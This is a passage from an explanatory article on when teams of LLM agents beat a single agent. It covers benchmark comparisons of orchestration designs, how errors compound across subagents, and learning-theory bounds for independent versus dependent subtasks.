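In the same report, a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the team's 17.8. Much of the benefit of subagents may therefore come from keeping each agent's context short. The table also doesn't include an untrained lead agent with the same subagents, so it doesn't show how much the training added, although accuracy and the use of parallel subagents both rose during training.

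Moonshot has since made its teams larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, gives the limits as 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. Kimi was the only industrial system in the survey whose developer had disclosed training the lead agent by reinforcement learning.

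### Five designs with the same budget

A fairer test of splitting gives a team and a single agent the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the prompts, tools and budgets for reasoning the same. The designs were:

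- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without checking them;
- a lead agent with subagents;
- agents that debate with each other directly;
- a hybrid with a lead agent and some direct discussion.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with subagents |
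|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Workbench, office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Records of the runs show why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations. None needed the others' findings to begin, and the lead agent combined all the findings at the end. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. When a lead agent split up this task, it had one subagent look up the recipe,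 another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third subtask was necessary, and the other two used up part of the budget.

All four team designs did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%. Direct debate worked best on web research, where it raised the score by 9%. Splitting made almost no difference on average across all the benchmarks and team designs (−0.3%).

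Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict when a team would help. Its most reliable finding is that teams add less when a single agent already does well, and they put the break-even point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The single agent scored below 45% on the first three benchmarks in the table, but the lead agent clearly helped on only one of them. Teams also sometimes helped when the single agent scored above 45%. Debating agents did 6% better than a single agent on Workbench, and the Kimi team improved on a single agent that scored 60.6%, although Moonshot did not hold the total amount of work equal in the Kimi comparison.

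It isn't entirely clear how equal the budgets were in this study either. Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded in 46.6% of cases and teams with a lead agent in 46.3%. But the teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. With equal token budgets, successes per thousand tokens should have been nearly the same for both. The budget may have excluded some tokens, such as those in messages between agents.

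In a separate experiment on web research, Kim and colleagues built teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong lead agent. A lead agent that divides the work well apparently can't make up for subagents that are bad at searching.

### How errors reach the final answer

When a task needs a part from each subagent, their failure rates add up in the worst case, as in the buttons task, so a team of n unchecked subagents fails at most n times as often as one subagent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for teams with a lead agent. If the lead agent detects and removes a fraction d of the errors, the team fails at most n(1 − d) times as often as one subagent.

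If five subagents each make an error 10% of the time and nobody checks their work, at least one error gets through in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of attempts, about four times the rate for one subagent. If the lead agent catches 60% of errors, each part is wrong 4% of the time, and the team fails in 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, of attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the lead agent is equally likely to catch each one. Such a check would miss the false board member, because neither report contains an error.

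Kim and colleagues report a much larger effect, with independent agents amplifying errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a lead agent by a factor of 4.4. But these factors are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not counts of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, teams with a lead agent 53.7%, and independent agents 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

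The lead agent helped most with omissions. Agents failed to use a relevant fact they had already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, but in only 8.3% with a lead agent. In the hybrid design, agents misread messages or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% when all communication went through the lead agent.

Some newer systems add reviewers. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), agents post to a shared board, and a subagent that finishes its task becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. The lead agent can assign tasks and read the board but cannot do research itself. The software prevents it from sending its report until all tasks have ended and all agents are idle, or until a time limit passes. This is meant to stop the team from agreeing on an answer too early.

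### Learning independent and dependent subtasks

Splitting a task also affects how many examples the agents need to learn it. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) derives upper bounds on this number for language models. It compares one model that writes a whole answer with K models that each write one section in turn. Subtasks are *independent* if the score for each section depends only on that section, and *dependent* if it also depends on earlier sections.

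Let d be the number of adjustable parameters in the single model, dᵢ the number in the model for section i, and ε the permitted gap between the learned policy's average reward and the best possible one. Suppose d is 1,200, each of four smaller models has 300 parameters, and ε is 0.1. Without constants and logarithmic terms, the bounds are:

| Arrangement | Bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One model | d/ε² | 120,000 |
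| Four models, independent subtasks | largest dᵢ/ε² | 30,000 |
| Four models, dependent subtasks | K² × (sum of all dᵢ)/ε² | 1,920,000 |

If the subtasks are independent, all four models can learn from the same examples, so the hardest subtask determines how many examples they need. If one model needed 900 parameters and the others 100 each, the bound would be 90,000 examples, and splitting would save only a quarter.

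When subtasks depend on each other, an early mistake can spoil later sections. In the worst case, each model then has to be K times as accurate, which takes K² times as many examples. To match the single model, four models could have only 1,200/16 = 75 parameters in total, about 19 each. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller than a factor of 64. The models in this analysis can read everything written before their turn, so the penalty arises even without the hidden information that subagents face.

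A designer may be tempted to treat slightly dependent subtasks as independent. Su and Wu measure the harm with α, the largest difference between the true reward and the reward that the separate subtasks add up to. Training on the subtasks could overrate a poor policy by α and underrate the best one by α, so even with unlimited examples it could choose a policy that is 2α worse than the best. The remaining permitted error is ε − 2α, and the bound becomes

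largest dᵢ/(ε − 2α)².

In the example with four equal models, the bound is 30,000 when α is 0. It rises to about 83,000 when α is 0.02 and reaches the single model's 120,000 when α is 0.025. At 0.05, no number of examples is enough for the guarantee.

Su and Wu tested these predictions on artificial data and on school mathematics problems, using a small language model. For independent subtasks, they combined several unrelated questions into one task. For dependent subtasks, one agent worked out the reasoning and another used it to write the solution. Separate agents learned faster when the subtasks were independent, and a single agent learned faster when they were dependent. The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't test the exact factors. They also concern training, so they don't directly predict how well a team of already trained models will do.

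### One agent or many

A single agent has the full context and never has to guess what another agent has assumed. Cognition, a developer of coding agents, made this argument for using a single agent in 2025, according to LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Cognition used toy examples to show that splitting a task makes it harder to give each subagent the right context. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found that all four team designs did somewhat worse than a single agent at repairing software.

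Anthropic has also become more cautious about subagents. In April 2026, its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommended starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. In October, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay if the main agent loads instructions and tools as it needs them. Better management of one agent's context can replace some of what subagents provide, as with the Kimi agent that discarded its history.

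Some jobs need to be divided because they are too large for one agent. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page hosted by Columbia University's DAPLab, the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used the Prove2Me platform, which divides a large theorem into smaller statements for agents to prove in parallel, records which statements depend on which, and lets agents search for results they can reuse. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and repeated each other's work.

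The steps of this proof depend on each other at least as much as the parts of a program do, yet the division worked, probably because a theorem's statement contains everything another agent needs to use it without reading the proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement. If the agents prove every intermediate theorem, and the final one follows from them, the team is guaranteed to have a correct proof. Two lists of board members give no such guarantee, because each can be correct by criteria that the other doesn't share.

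In November 2026, Anthropic announced that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general-purpose tools. The agents still shared a database, so the result doesn't show that this many agents could have reproduced the proof without a common record.

For smaller jobs, a designer can divide the reading but leave the writing to one agent. Claude Code has a built-in subagent called Explore that searches a codebase with read-only tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, using Explore keeps search results out of the main agent's context. Since Explore cannot edit files, it cannot create a merge conflict. But the main agent has to rely on the search being thorough, because its next edit may break a function in a file that Explore failed to mention.
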